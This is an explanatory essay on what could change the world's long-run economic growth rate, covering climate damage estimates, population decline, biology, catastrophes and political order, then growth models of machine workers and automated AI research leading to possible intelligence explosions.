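The higher estimate depends on extrapolation, because Bilal and Känzig have to assume, as most studies in this field do, that small, temporary changes in temperature reveal the effect of a large, permanent one. Their results also imply that the world would already be more than 20% richer without the warming since 1960. They say nobody noticed the loss because it came in small steps, hidden by ordinary ups and downs. That may be right, but it makes the claim hard to check. The EDHEC Climate Institute, a French research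 centre, adds that a single global figure hides differences between places.

### The retracted Nature paper

The best-known recent estimate of climate change's economic damage no longer stands. *The economic commitment of climate change*, published in Nature in April 2024 by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, projected that climate change would reduce incomes by 19% within 26 years, at a cost of $38 trillion a year by 2049. It projected a loss of 62% of world output in 2100, about three times what similar studies had found.

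As Retraction Watch (2025) reports, critics traced much of the excess to faulty data from Uzbekistan. When they removed that data, the result came close to earlier estimates. Christof Schötz, another researcher at the Potsdam institute, objected that the paper treated regions with linked economies as independent evidence. He found that the results were no longer statistically significant once this was corrected. Nature judged the necessary changes too large for a correction, and the authors retracted the paper in December 2025. According to the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025), they will submit a new version for review.

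Their revised estimate for the first 26 years is 17%, and defenders, including the EDHEC Climate Institute in *Climate economics isn't broken*, point to how little it changed. The institute's own projections, which use other data, are about the same size. But the authors changed their method along with the data, so the small change in their estimate is weaker confirmation than it looks. Schötz says the revision still doesn't resolve his objection. A forum of central banks had already adopted the original figures for its climate scenarios.

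Curtin and Burgess (2026), in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*, doubt that better data will settle how climate affects the economy. They repeated prominent studies with small changes and found the results fragile. Countries differ in how heat affects them, people adapt as they get richer, and a few economic disasters or miracles can substantially change an estimate. They don't deny that carbon emissions do harm. Hsiang (2025), in *The Global Economic Impact of Climate Change*, is more confident because he looks at health, harvests, conflict and migration as well as output, and finds that the evidence increasingly converges on substantial losses. These positions are compatible, since the direction of an effect can be clear while its size remains very uncertain.

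### Does warming slow growth for good?

Much of the disagreement is about whether heat reduces the level of output, a loss that stops growing once temperatures stop rising, or reduces the growth rate, a loss that keeps compounding. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) includes a growth-based estimate in which 3°C of warming lowers annual growth by about 0.6 percentage points. An economy growing at 1.4% instead of 2% would be about 45% smaller after a century.

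*Economic Impacts of Climate Change in the United States* (2025) compares eight published formulas for economic damage from climate change, using the same assumptions about the future. The formula in which warming permanently affects growth gives a loss of 16.5% of American output in 2100, an extreme outlier among the eight. It comes from a 2015 paper by Marshall Burke, Solomon Hsiang and Edward Miguel, who put the worldwide loss at 23% by 2100. Barker disputes that result in *Global Non-Linear Effect of Temperature on Economic Production*.

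Newer work falls somewhere in between. *Macroeconomic Consequences of Sustained Warming* (Centorrino, Massetti and colleagues, 2026) finds that growth slows while temperatures are rising and then recovers. Bilal and Känzig also assume that warming affects the level of output. On this evidence, climate change is most likely a long drag on output. Even a severe drag would end some time after warming stopped, so it probably wouldn't be a lasting regime change. Climate change also doesn't depend on AI, although data centres add to electricity use and faster growth could add to emissions.

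### Longer lives and abler people

Biology could raise output by keeping people at work for longer or by making them better at it. The UN expects life expectancy to rise slowly, from 73.3 years in 2024 to 77.4 in 2054, and a driver would have to do much more than that. Bogojević, Balaž and Karapandža (2008), in *Consequences of increased longevity on wealth, fertility, and population growth*, modelled a society in which people could repeatedly buy life extension. In their model, some people live indefinitely while others don't, and the economy can keep growing with a population of stable size. But the model is very simple, and it doesn't cover when such treatments might exist or how much they would add to output.

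A treatment for adults could act quickly. If people worked for 55 years instead of 45, the workforce would eventually be about a fifth larger, which is a level effect. Ending death could do more, and it is one of Jones's three ways out of the Empty Planet. But it would work only if people kept having children throughout their longer lives. If women still had only 1.5 children each, each generation would be about three-quarters the size of the one before, and the population would approach a ceiling even if nobody died.

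Embryo selection aims to raise ability instead. Doctors fertilise several eggs, test the embryos' genes and implant the one with the best predicted score for some trait. In 2014 Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, then both at Oxford, calculated that choosing the best of ten embryos could raise IQ by about 11 points if the predictions were perfect. In 2019 the geneticist Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated that the same choice would gain about 2.5 points with the genetic scores then available, which were far from perfect.

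Selection would also take decades to have its full effect on output, because the children have to grow up first. Suppose parents of a tenth of all babies used selection from 2030 onwards, and those children produced 10% more than they otherwise would have. The first would turn 20 in 2050, but it would take until around 2095 for everyone of working age to have been born since the practice began. Output would then be 1% higher. If every parent used selection, the gain would be 10%, or about 0.2 percentage points a year from 2050 to 2095.

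Averages may understate the effect, because exceptional people probably produce more than their share of new ideas. If the average IQ rose by 10 points, scores above 145 would be about seven times as common. But in Jones's model, even seven times as many researchers would not raise growth permanently, because ideas would soon become harder to find. With his central estimates, income would end up a little less than double what it would have been. Growth would stay faster only if parents kept improving on the previous generation, which would take twenty years or more each time. Nobody has a well-founded probability for any of this, and regulation and parents' reluctance could easily matter more than the genetics.

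### War and pandemics

Economies have recovered quickly from most disasters. Angus Maddison estimated that Germany's output fell by about two-thirds between 1944 and 1946, yet had passed its pre-war level by the mid-1950s. The influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920 killed about 2% of the world's population, and the economists Robert Barro, José Ursúa and Joanna Weng estimated that it cut output per person by 6% in a typical country. World output fell by about 3% in the first year of COVID-19 and grew by about 6% in the next.

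These were temporary spurts, possible because the knowledge behind the economy survived. The surviving Germans still knew how to run a steelworks and could buy machines and food from countries that the war had not ruined.

A large enough disaster would be different because it could leave no intact countries to help and too few people to keep specialised knowledge alive. In a small-scale example that Jones takes from Michael Kremer's work, people in Tasmania lost technologies over thousands of years of isolation, and the small population of nearby Flinders Island died out. Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole, which is reasonable as long as most of the world survives. Jones notes that if knowledge decays while population shrinks, living standards fall instead of levelling off.

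Low birth rates would make it harder for a population to recover from a catastrophe. The Black Death killed perhaps half of England's people, and the population took more than two centuries to recover, even though women had far more children than they do now. A modern population with fewer than two children per woman would not recover unless women began having more children.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants estimated the chance that, before 2100, a catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median was 9% among forecasters with a strong record and 20% among experts on such risks. These estimates include catastrophes caused by AI, so they overstate the risk from other causes. Most disasters of that size would leave billions of people alive, and a permanent change in growth would probably require something considerably worse.

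### Who rules, and what they allow

Political order can make an enormous difference to a single country. North and South Korea had similar incomes in the 1950s. The Bank of Korea estimates that income per person is now about 30 times as high in the South, which implies that it grew about five percentage points a year faster there for 70 years. Less drastic changes have smaller effects. Daron Acemoglu and colleagues found in 2019 that becoming a democracy raises a country's income per person by about 20% over the following 25 years. In 2023, IMF staff estimated that a severe split of world trade into rival blocs could cost up to 7% of world output.

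Most of these are level effects. South Korea grew fast largely because its firms could adopt technology already invented elsewhere, and such growth slows as a country approaches the richest economies. A bad government also usually has a limited effect on the world. China's rulers ended their ocean voyages in the fifteenth century, but Portuguese and Spanish captains were soon crossing the oceans.

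That protection depends on having many governments. A world state, or a few powers acting together, could stop research everywhere, and no rival would be left to show what people were missing. Growth might then stay near zero for as long as the order lasted. In 2008 the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government emerging in the next thousand years and then lasting for a thousand more. There is no past data to check this guess against. Such a government could arise without AI, but AI would probably help it last, because a ruler with automated police and soldiers needs fewer loyal people.

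### The case for putting population first

Among likely changes, population decline has the best claim to matter more than machine intelligence, though a catastrophe that ended civilisation would matter more than any other driver. Population decline needs no new invention, whereas machine intelligence might never arrive, or might do everything except find new ideas. The UN considers a peak in world population this century probable, and birth rates in most rich countries are already low enough to lead to eventual decline. Many hopes for AI rest on the theory that more researchers produce faster growth, and the same theory implies that having fewer researchers would slow it. In Jones's model, after a century of 1% annual population decline, 37% of the people would remain and world product would be little more than half its starting size.

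This is a good argument, but much of its force depends on what population decline is compared with. In the model, if population falls by 1% a year for a century, income per person ends 43 to 55% above where it began, compared with 59 to 73% if population stays stable. Shrinkage therefore lowers income per person by only about 10%. Most of the slowdown comes earlier, when population stops growing. Keeping growth in income per person at 1% a year for the whole century would require population to rise by about 3% a year, which nobody expects. World product falls sharply mostly because there are fewer people, which may matter a great deal for other reasons.

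Timing also favours machine intelligence. On the UN's projections there will be more people in 2100 than there are today, so there is a long time to develop such machines before the world runs short of researchers. Even if other tasks became bottlenecks, automating mental work could raise output by 19 to 50%, which would more than offset a loss of 10%. Machines that could do research would also remove the shortage of researchers that causes the slowdown. If machines can't do research, population decline is probably the most likely cause of the next regime change, which would be a change to slower growth.

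| Driver | How it would act | Published estimates | When | How likely | Growth rate or level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population decline | Fewer people look for ideas | Income per person levels off at 1.6 to 1.9 times its starting level | Peak in the mid-2080s, with effects over centuries | 80% chance of a peak by 2100 | Growth rate, downwards |
| Climate change | Heat and extreme weather lower productivity | Loss of 3 to 53% of output at 3°C | Builds up through this century | Some loss almost certain, size disputed | Probably level |
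| Biology | Longer working lives, abler workers | About 2.5 IQ points from the best of ten embryos; no good estimate for output | After 2050 for embryo selection, sooner for adult treatments | No sound estimate | Level, unless the gains keep repeating |
| War or pandemic | Kills people, destroys capital and perhaps knowledge | From 3% of world output (2020) to two-thirds of one country's (Germany, 1944–46) | At any time | 9 to 20% by 2100 for a catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity | Level, unless survivors can't rebuild |
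| Political order | Opens or closes trade and research | Loss of up to 7% of world output from a trade split; gain of 20% from democracy in one country | At any time | Only guesses | Level in one country; growth rate if worldwide and lasting |

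## Workers that can be manufactured: the growth argument for machine intelligence

A country that saves part of its output can build more factories, lorries and computers, but its number of workers depends on birth rates and migration. Labour is therefore the one major input that investment can't multiply. The main argument for expecting machine intelligence to bring a regime change is that it would remove this limit.

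### Why extra machines add less and less

Many growth models start from the formula

$$Y = A\,K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$$

where $Y$ is output, $K$ is capital, $L$ is labour and $A$ is total factor productivity. The exponent $\alpha$ is capital's share of income, here 0.3, and the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1. If capital and labour both double, output doubles. If only capital doubles, output rises by 23%, and even ten times the capital merely doubles output. Davidson gives the example of handing out more and more laptops. The first ones make people more productive, but eventually there is nobody left to use them.

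Suppose an economy invests 20% of its output, has capital worth 2.5 years of output, and loses 5% of that capital each year to wear and tear. Each unit of capital yields 0.4 units of output a year, of which 0.08 goes into new capital, so capital grows by 8% minus 5%, or 3%. But with the same workers and technology, output grows more slowly than capital, so each unit of capital yields less and less until investment only just replaces what wears out. By then capital has nearly doubled and output has risen by about 22%. Growth then stops until the economy gets more workers or better technology.

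### When machines can do the workers' jobs

Now suppose that a machine costing $c$ can do everything a worker does, including physical work, and that machines soon far outnumber people. Investors put a fraction $f$ of all capital, $W$, into machine workers and the rest into ordinary equipment. Then $K=(1-f)W$ and $L=fW/c$, so

$$Y = A\,(1-f)^{\alpha}\left(\frac{f}{c}\right)^{1-\alpha} W$$

Everything in front of $W$ stays fixed, so doubling total capital always doubles output. The diminishing returns have gone, because investors can buy a worker for every new piece of equipment. If $i$ is the share of output invested, $b$ the yearly output from each unit of capital and $\delta$ the rate of depreciation, the growth rate is

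$$g = i\,b - \delta$$

The figures below are an illustration, not a forecast.

| Share of output invested | Yearly output per unit of capital | Depreciation | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.4 | 5% | 3% |
| 50% | 0.4 | 5% | 15% |
| 50% | 0.8 | 5% | 35% |

The first row has the same 3% growth as the economy with human workers, but this growth no longer fades, so output could keep growing with no new technology and no more people. World product already grows at about 3% a year, however, so replacing labour removes a limit on growth without making it fast. Fast growth also needs much higher investment or much more output from each unit of capital, which cheaper machine workers would provide. With only 20% invested, growth of 30% would require 1.75 units of output per unit of capital, more than four times the figure in the first row. Faster depreciation would also slow growth, and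 computers go out of date faster than buildings. If owners had to replace 20% of all capital each year, growth in the last row would be 20%.

### From 4% growth to 45%

Hanson gave three reasons in IEEE Spectrum for expecting machine intelligence to greatly increase economic growth. Firms could copy a machine worker far faster than parents and schools can raise a human one, and he thought this alone could easily double or quadruple growth rates. The cost of computing has long fallen much faster than the economy has grown, so machine workers would get cheaper at that pace. People improve a technology faster when more of them use and study it, so a growing machine workforce should speed up progress in computers.

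An earlier paper, by Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, puts numbers on the first two reasons. In its simplest model, the growth rate is

$$g=\frac{a+\ell n+mp}{1-k-m}$$

Here $a$ is general technical progress (1% a year), $n$ is human population growth (1.5%) and $p$ is the rate at which computer prices fall. He assumed that prices halve every two years, which makes $p$ about 35%. The other letters are exponents in the production formula: $\ell$ for work that only people do, $m$ for computers and $k$ for all other capital, including education. He set $k$ at 0.5.

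At first, machine workers are too expensive to be worth building, $\ell$ is 0.25 and $m$ is 0.02. Growth is then 4.3% a year. Once machines take over human work, $\ell$ drops to zero and $m$ rises to 0.27. Growth becomes 45%, and output doubles every 18 months. (This is a continuous rate, so output over a full year would rise by 57%.)

Most of the growth in this model comes from falling computer prices. If prices halved every four years instead of two, growth with machine intelligence would be 25%. If they stopped falling, growth would be 4.3% with machine intelligence and 2.9% with human workers.

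Hanson assumes that firms can build machine workers instantly and that the machines never wear out, which favours fast growth. He also assumes that doubling every input together raises output by only about 70% and that faster economic growth does not speed up technical progress, which holds growth back. The results are sensitive to the model's exponents. When Hanson raised them all by a fifth and adjusted technical progress to keep the starting rate about the same, the doubling time with machine intelligence dropped from 18 months to under six. Reserving a fifth of labour's role for humans lengthened it from 18 months to 27. This effect is mild partly because an elasticity of 1 means that a shortage of human services can slow growth but never cap output.

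In a second version of the model, machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where people have the smallest advantage. In Hanson's example, machines could go from doing 25% of job types to 75% in four years, if people's advantage in the last of those jobs was three times their advantage in the first. He assumed that output per person would meanwhile grow by 22% a year, which partly presumes the result. But with growth of 3%, the shift would still take only about six years by his equation.

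In the model, wages rise while machines do few jobs, but can eventually fall as fast as computer prices unless people especially value services from other people. The owners of capital could still become much richer.

Hanson cited his own extrapolation from economic history to show that such growth was not absurd. It gave a median date of about 2025 for the economy's doubling time to fall to one or two years, and that date has passed without such a change. This is a failure of the extrapolation, not of the growth model, which only describes what would follow once machines were cheap and capable enough.

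### An old loop with machines in it

Davidson calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Labour was accumulable in the old loop between people and ideas until birth rates fell, and machine workers would make it accumulable again.

He then took models that economists had designed to explain modern growth and changed one assumption, so that capital could replace labour very effectively. With plausible numbers, the models typically produced explosive growth. In many of them, an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour above 1 is enough, so machines don't have to be perfect replacements for people. In the restaurant, extra ovens could then increase the number of meals without limit, even with the same three cooks.

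The agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they share most of their structure. Economists fitted them to a period when labour could not be accumulated, so nobody has tested them under conditions where it can be.

Davidson put the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time at more than 30%, and the chance that it then brings explosive growth at more than a third. Together these give a chance of more than 10% that explosive growth occurs by 2100. This is a lower bound, and his own estimate, given elsewhere in the report, is about 30%. In the most thorough expert survey he found on growth to 2100, every respondent was 90% sure that output per person would grow by less than 5% a year on average. But the survey provided no information about advanced AI, and the respondents rated their own expertise at only about 6 out of 10.

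### What a machine worker might cost

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, reviewed three arguments for explosive growth. One is that machine workers could also do research, so doubling all inputs would more than double output and growth would keep speeding up. Another is that the number of machine workers could grow very fast even if technology stood still.

They consider the third argument, which concerns a one-time gain, less robust. If machines took over 90% of tasks and people moved to the remaining 10%, output could rise a hundredfold with an elasticity of 0.5. Growth would be explosive if this took less than about 17 years. But nobody knows what share of tasks would resist automation, and the change could take much longer.

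The argument about numbers is the easiest to check, because it produces a price. Using American output, employment and capital in 2019, Erdil and Besiroglu calculated that growth would exceed 30% a year if a machine worker cost no more than

$$c = \$150{,}000 \times i^{10/7}$$

where $i$ is again the share of output invested. They combined a best guess for the human brain's computing power, $10^{15}$ operations a second, with chip prices at the time and got a cost of about $15,000 per worker. The economy would then have to invest 20% of its output, which is an ordinary figure for a Western country.

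Twenty percent of American output in 2019 was about $4 trillion. In the model, 70% of investment goes to machine workers, so the economy would buy about 190 million of them in the first year, more than the entire American workforce. Output would then grow very fast, but it's unclear where the chips would come from, since Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million such workers. They acknowledge that their calculation ignores the effect of demand on prices.

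The 20% figure also depends on several favourable assumptions:

- The software uses computing power as efficiently as the brain does. If a worker needed $10^{16}$ operations a second, which is towards the high end of estimates for the brain, the cost would be $150,000 and the economy would have to invest its entire output.
- Depreciation is negligible, although their price estimate assumes that chips last three years. With depreciation of about 30% a year, the economy would have to invest 40%.
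- No machine worker needs a body. An industrial robot system for a job such as spot welding cost around $100,000. If half of all machine workers needed one, the average cost would be $65,000 and the required investment share about 56%.

But Erdil and Besiroglu report that the price of a given amount of computing halves roughly every two and a half years, so a machine worker's computing would cost about a sixteenth as much after a decade. Firms could also copy their best machine worker as often as they liked, which they can't do with their best employee. The calculation shows that 30% growth need not require an extraordinary rate of saving if computing is cheap enough, though it doesn't show that machine intelligence would normally produce such growth.

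### Nine objections and their ratings

Erdil and Besiroglu also rated how likely each of nine objections was to block explosive growth.

| Objection | Chance that it blocks explosive growth | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | 10–33% | The gains would tempt countries to break ranks; Britain failed to keep its industrial machinery from spreading abroad |
| Land, energy or other inputs run short | 10–33% | Present use is far below the physical maximum |
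| Automation proceeds slowly | 10–33% | The last tasks add the most, so growth would still surge near the end |
| AI systems are too hard to control or trust | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks, perhaps a quarter |
| Statistics fail to show the growth | 10–33% | Official output figures have not been badly biased in the past |
| Research proves harder than expected | 1–10% | A growing machine workforce could be enough |
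| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | Output could rise eightfold even on pessimistic assumptions |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics sets limits | 1–10% | They are too distant to matter this century |

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not (33 to 66%) if machines become able to do nearly all work. That is higher than the probability implied by their ratings of the individual objections. If the objections are independent, the chance that none of them blocks explosive growth is about 24% using the middle of each range, and 9% using the top.

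Erdil and Besiroglu reply that the objections are not independent. For example, if intelligence is very good at getting around obstacles, several objections weaken at once. This is a sound reason to go above 24%, but they don't calculate how far, so the final estimate is largely a judgment. They also call any estimate below 20% unreasonably low, which seems too strong when their own ratings allow an estimate that low.

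### Results that depend on exact values

In the simple model, growth continues at a steady rate only if doubling all capital exactly doubles output. Growth eventually fades if output rises by slightly less, and accelerates without limit if it rises by slightly more. The economist Robert Solow said of an older model with this property that one would have to "believe in the tooth fairy" to expect such luck. Small changes can have large effects in such models. In one of Hanson's variations, where technology improves with experience, the doubling time falls from 16 years to 13 months when machines take over less than 4% of labour's role. With a little more automation, the model has no steady growth rate.

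Solow's remark applies less well to an economy with machine workers. He was criticising a model that assumed constant returns to capital alone, even though people still did the work. If the workers are machines too, there is reason to expect that doubling capital would double output, because a firm can build a second factory and staff it with copies of the same machines.

A small departure from exact doubling would also make little difference for the first decade or two, although the exact value determines what happens in the very long run. In the last row of the growth illustration, if doubling capital raised output by 87% instead of 100%, growth would start at about 31% a year and would still be about 24% after capital had grown tenfold.

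Davidson adds that most models of steady growth need equally exact values. The objection is therefore no reason to expect growth to stay as it is. He takes the difficulty of explaining steady growth as a sign that it may be temporary, and that growth could later speed up or slow down.

### Land and energy

The argument about the second factory assumes that there is somewhere to build it and enough power to run it. In one of Davidson's models, land and natural resources have an exponent of 0.1 and machines do all the work. Growth then settles at nine times the rate of technical progress, so progress of 1% a year gives growth of 9%, which is about three times as fast as today but well short of explosive. Even this may overstate growth, because the model assumes that other inputs can replace land and energy fairly easily. An input that is hard to replace can become much more important when it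 runs short, as oil did in the 1970s.

Erdil and Besiroglu estimate that the Earth receives about a thousand times as much energy from the sun as people use, and that buildings and cities cover about 1.5 million of the planet's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. If land use rose in step with output, growth of 30% a year would fill all the habitable land in about 16 years. That would leave no farms or forests, so people would presumably stop much earlier. A fivefold increase in built-up land would take about six years. More efficient use of land would make these times considerably longer. On these figures, land would not prevent explosive growth, though it could limit how long the growth lasts.

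We also can't infer from a high ceiling how fast people and machines can build towards it. The best precedent for a large economy is China, which grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, largely by catching up with richer countries. Erdil and Besiroglu note that 30% is only double the fastest growth China achieved over short periods, and that machines would help with the building. Davidson points out that people already manage businesses that grow by 30% a year. But those businesses buy their land, power and equipment from an economy growing much more slowly, and the whole world can't do that.

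Erdil and Besiroglu reasoned that growth had accelerated about thirtyfold since the farming era before one bottleneck, human population, stopped the acceleration. From this, a simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance that another bottleneck would appear before growth became ten times faster. They lowered this to between 10 and 33%, partly because they argued that a rush of new machine workers could produce explosive growth for a while anyway. Neither figure deserves much confidence, because the 40% is based on only one past case.

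### Would people save enough?

Machine workers would greatly raise the return on saving. In the first row of the growth illustration, people do the work and wages take 70% of output, which leaves capital a return of about 7% a year after depreciation. If machines did the work and each unit of capital still produced 0.4 units of output, the owners of capital would receive all the output and their return would be 35%.

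But people who expect to be far richer in a few years also have a reason to spend more now. Erdil and Besiroglu mention this effect and think wealth might become concentrated among people who save a lot. They don't estimate which effect would be larger.

Hanson's other equations, unlike his growth formula, show how much saving this growth requires. One kind of investor he considers values every 1% rise in consumption equally, however rich they already are. If such investors discount the future by 2% a year, growth of 45% implies an interest rate of 47% and investment of about 74% of output, compared with 36% before machine intelligence. Both investment shares include spending on education. The required share would be lower if investors demanded a higher return, since they would then build less capital for each unit of output.

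Another objection is that if the number of machine workers doubled but nobody invented better products, people might not want more of the same goods. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder, but reply that in most countries, raising everyone to the living standard of the richest residents would multiply output many times without any new technology. That leaves a lot of room for growth, but only if the people who want the goods can pay for them. If wages fell as in Hanson's model, people without capital would have little to spend or save, and the owners of the machines would decide how much the economy invested.

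Some East Asian economies have saved about 40% of their output. At that level of investment, the simple formula gives growth of 11% a year if each unit of capital produces 0.4 units of output, and 27% if it produces 0.8.

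## Machines that do research: when progress speeds itself up and when it fades

Machine workers could do research as well as production, including research into better machine workers. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good imagined a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good wrote that the result would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

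"Unquestionably" is too strong, because each improvement may be harder to find than the one before. If a new machine is 10% faster at research but the next improvement takes 20% more work, that improvement will take about 9% longer than the last one. If this pattern continued, the machines would keep getting better, but more and more slowly.

### How long each doubling takes

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from the equation that most models of this process use:

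$$\dot A = k\,A^{r}$$

Here $A$ is the capability of AI systems, $\dot A$ is the rate at which it rises, and $k$ sets the overall pace. The exponent $r$ measures how strongly that rate depends on the current level of $A$. Each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1-r}$ times as long as the last.

At $r = 1$, every doubling takes the same time. At $r = 0.5$, each doubling takes 41% longer than the last, so if the first takes 12 months, the second takes 17 and the third 24. At $r = 1.5$, each takes 29% less time than the last, so a first doubling of 12 months is followed by one of 8.5 months and one of 6, and infinitely many doublings would take a total of about 41 months.

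To find what determines $r$, Ord turns to Jones's model of ideas, which also produces the Empty Planet:

$$\dot A = \delta\,L^{\lambda}A^{1-\beta}$$

$L$ is the number of researchers and $\delta$ is their productivity. As before, $\lambda$ measures how much extra researchers add, and $\beta$ measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If researchers duplicate one another's work, $\lambda$ is below 1. With a fixed number of human researchers, $r$ is $1-\beta$, so progress fades if ideas get any harder to find.

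Automated researchers change this because better software increases their number. If $A$ measures how efficiently AI systems use computing hardware, a fixed stock of hardware $C$ can run $L = CA$ researchers. Substituting this into Jones's equation gives

$$\dot A = \delta\,C^{\lambda}A^{1+\lambda-\beta}$$

so $r = 1+\lambda-\beta$. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, meaning that the extra researchers from one improvement more than make up for the greater difficulty of the next. Kremer's loop between people and ideas worked in the same way, with births in place of copies. Ord points out that this is really a model of an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since nothing in it makes any single system more intelligent.

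### What past research suggests

The ratio $\lambda/\beta$, known as the returns to research, is above 1 exactly when $r$ is. It is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. When progress is steady, it equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes comparing these growth rates as the conventional way to judge whether the loop would explode. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* makes this comparison and concludes that AI software probably improves faster than the research effort behind it grows.

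Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, compares published estimates with one of his own.

| What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Computer vision, first study | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Computer vision, second study | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Mainly the cost of running AI systems (Tadepalli) | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |

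Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes values below it. The estimates may also be too high for an economy in which hardware stops growing. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) explain in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that researchers' hardware grew rapidly during the years these estimates cover. Some software advances, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, help much more in large training runs than in small ones, so an estimate can credit software with gains that also required more hardware. Most estimates also leave out improvements that companies make to a model after its main training run, which could make the estimates too low.

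Chan, Winter and 20 co-authors calculate what would happen if AI systems did all AI research and no other bottleneck appeared. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. The group uses averages from three fields of AI, 1.40 for $\lambda$ and 1.01 for $\beta$, and assumes that efficiency first doubles in 4.5 months. Each later doubling would then take 76% as long as the one before, and after about a year and a half progress would be ten times as fast as today.

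A $\lambda$ of 1.40 is odd, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles their output. Jones's model doesn't allow values above 1. If we keep the same returns to research, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months with $\lambda$ at 1 and nearly four years with $\lambda$ at 0.5. So the returns to research determine whether progress speeds up, but how quickly also depends on how well researchers can work in parallel. Some problems have to be solved in order, and Epoch AI argues that such limits could delay an explosion.

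Computing hardware for experiments could also limit progress. The little evidence available suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues don't know whether experiments have to grow this way. Small experiments may reveal little about what works in a very large model, but researchers already extrapolate from small models with some success.

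### The time it takes to go round the loop

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, but AI companies build one system and then use it to help build the next. A training run alone can take three months or more. Ord therefore recalculates growth in separate rounds. Suppose capability starts at 1 and each round adds the square of the current level. Over five rounds it rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than three million. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity within the time of a single round. Growth in rounds is extremely fast but always finite, because only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date.

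Growth can reach infinity at a finite date only if successive rounds of improvement get shorter quickly enough. Ord takes an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI systems taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next one year and the next six months, and the pattern continues, then an endless series of doublings fits into four years. But if the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time has no limit and growth never reaches infinity. The amount each round adds hardly matters, as long as the gains don't shrink too quickly.

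Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds can get arbitrarily short. In the example with $r = 1.5$, the first five doublings take 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 and 3 months. If each round doubled efficiency and no round could take less than three months, every later doubling would also take three months. By month 41, when the continuous curve reaches infinity, efficiency would be about 130 times its starting level.

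Growth can also stay faster than exponential forever without reaching infinity in a finite time. This happens in the continuous model if $\dot A = A\log A$, which could describe researchers who each become slightly more productive as their numbers grow. Successive monthly growth rates of 10%, 20% and 30% would therefore not show that growth was heading to infinity in a finite time.

Ord's correction removes the date at which progress would become infinite, but it does much less to rule out very fast progress. Doubling every three months is a sixteenfold improvement each year, while most estimates of recent software progress are between about 1.5-fold and tenfold a year.

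### Better researchers as well as more of them

Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's hardware could run the equivalent of about 20 million expert researchers, give or take a factor of ten. They divide the amount of text OpenAI's systems can generate in a day by the amount that AI systems produce on a research task of up to eight hours. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's. Running that many would also take up all the hardware that now serves customers.

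Tadepalli objects to treating the number of researchers and their quality as interchangeable. If they were, enough first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He therefore separates progress in efficiency from progress in capability. Efficiency is how much work a given amount of hardware does on the research tasks that AI systems can perform. Capability is the share of research tasks they can perform.

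An intelligence explosion needs both efficiency and capability to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still do come to limit progress. If only capability improves, the same hardware has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of automated researchers doesn't grow. Each kind of progress has its own returns to research, and the lower of the two determines whether progress speeds up.

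In this model, progress can speed up without limit even though AI systems never take over every task, because the share left to people keeps shrinking. In Jones and Tonetti's calculation, by contrast, automating 95% of tasks brings a limited gain because the other 5% stays with people for good.

Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency and 3.45 for capability. When he drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, both were above 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion, because he chose the input ranges to cover the published evidence. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

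Tadepalli's capability estimate uses 96 tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. It relies on the strong assumption that the time an expert needs for a task determines whether an AI system can do it. On his figures, each time AI systems can handle tasks twice as long, they take over about 60% of the research work that people still do. But an expert may need only a minute to see that an experiment isn't worth running, and that judgment could be among the last things AI systems learn. If so, capability could be the bottleneck after all.

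### Software, chips and the wider economy

AI systems could also help design chips, and a richer economy could pay for more chips and more research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models both effects. Growth becomes explosive if the links between research fields and the extra money for research are together strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In a simple simulation, output became infinite within six years with full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other fields. Tasks that resist automation did not change this result as long as automation advanced fast enough.

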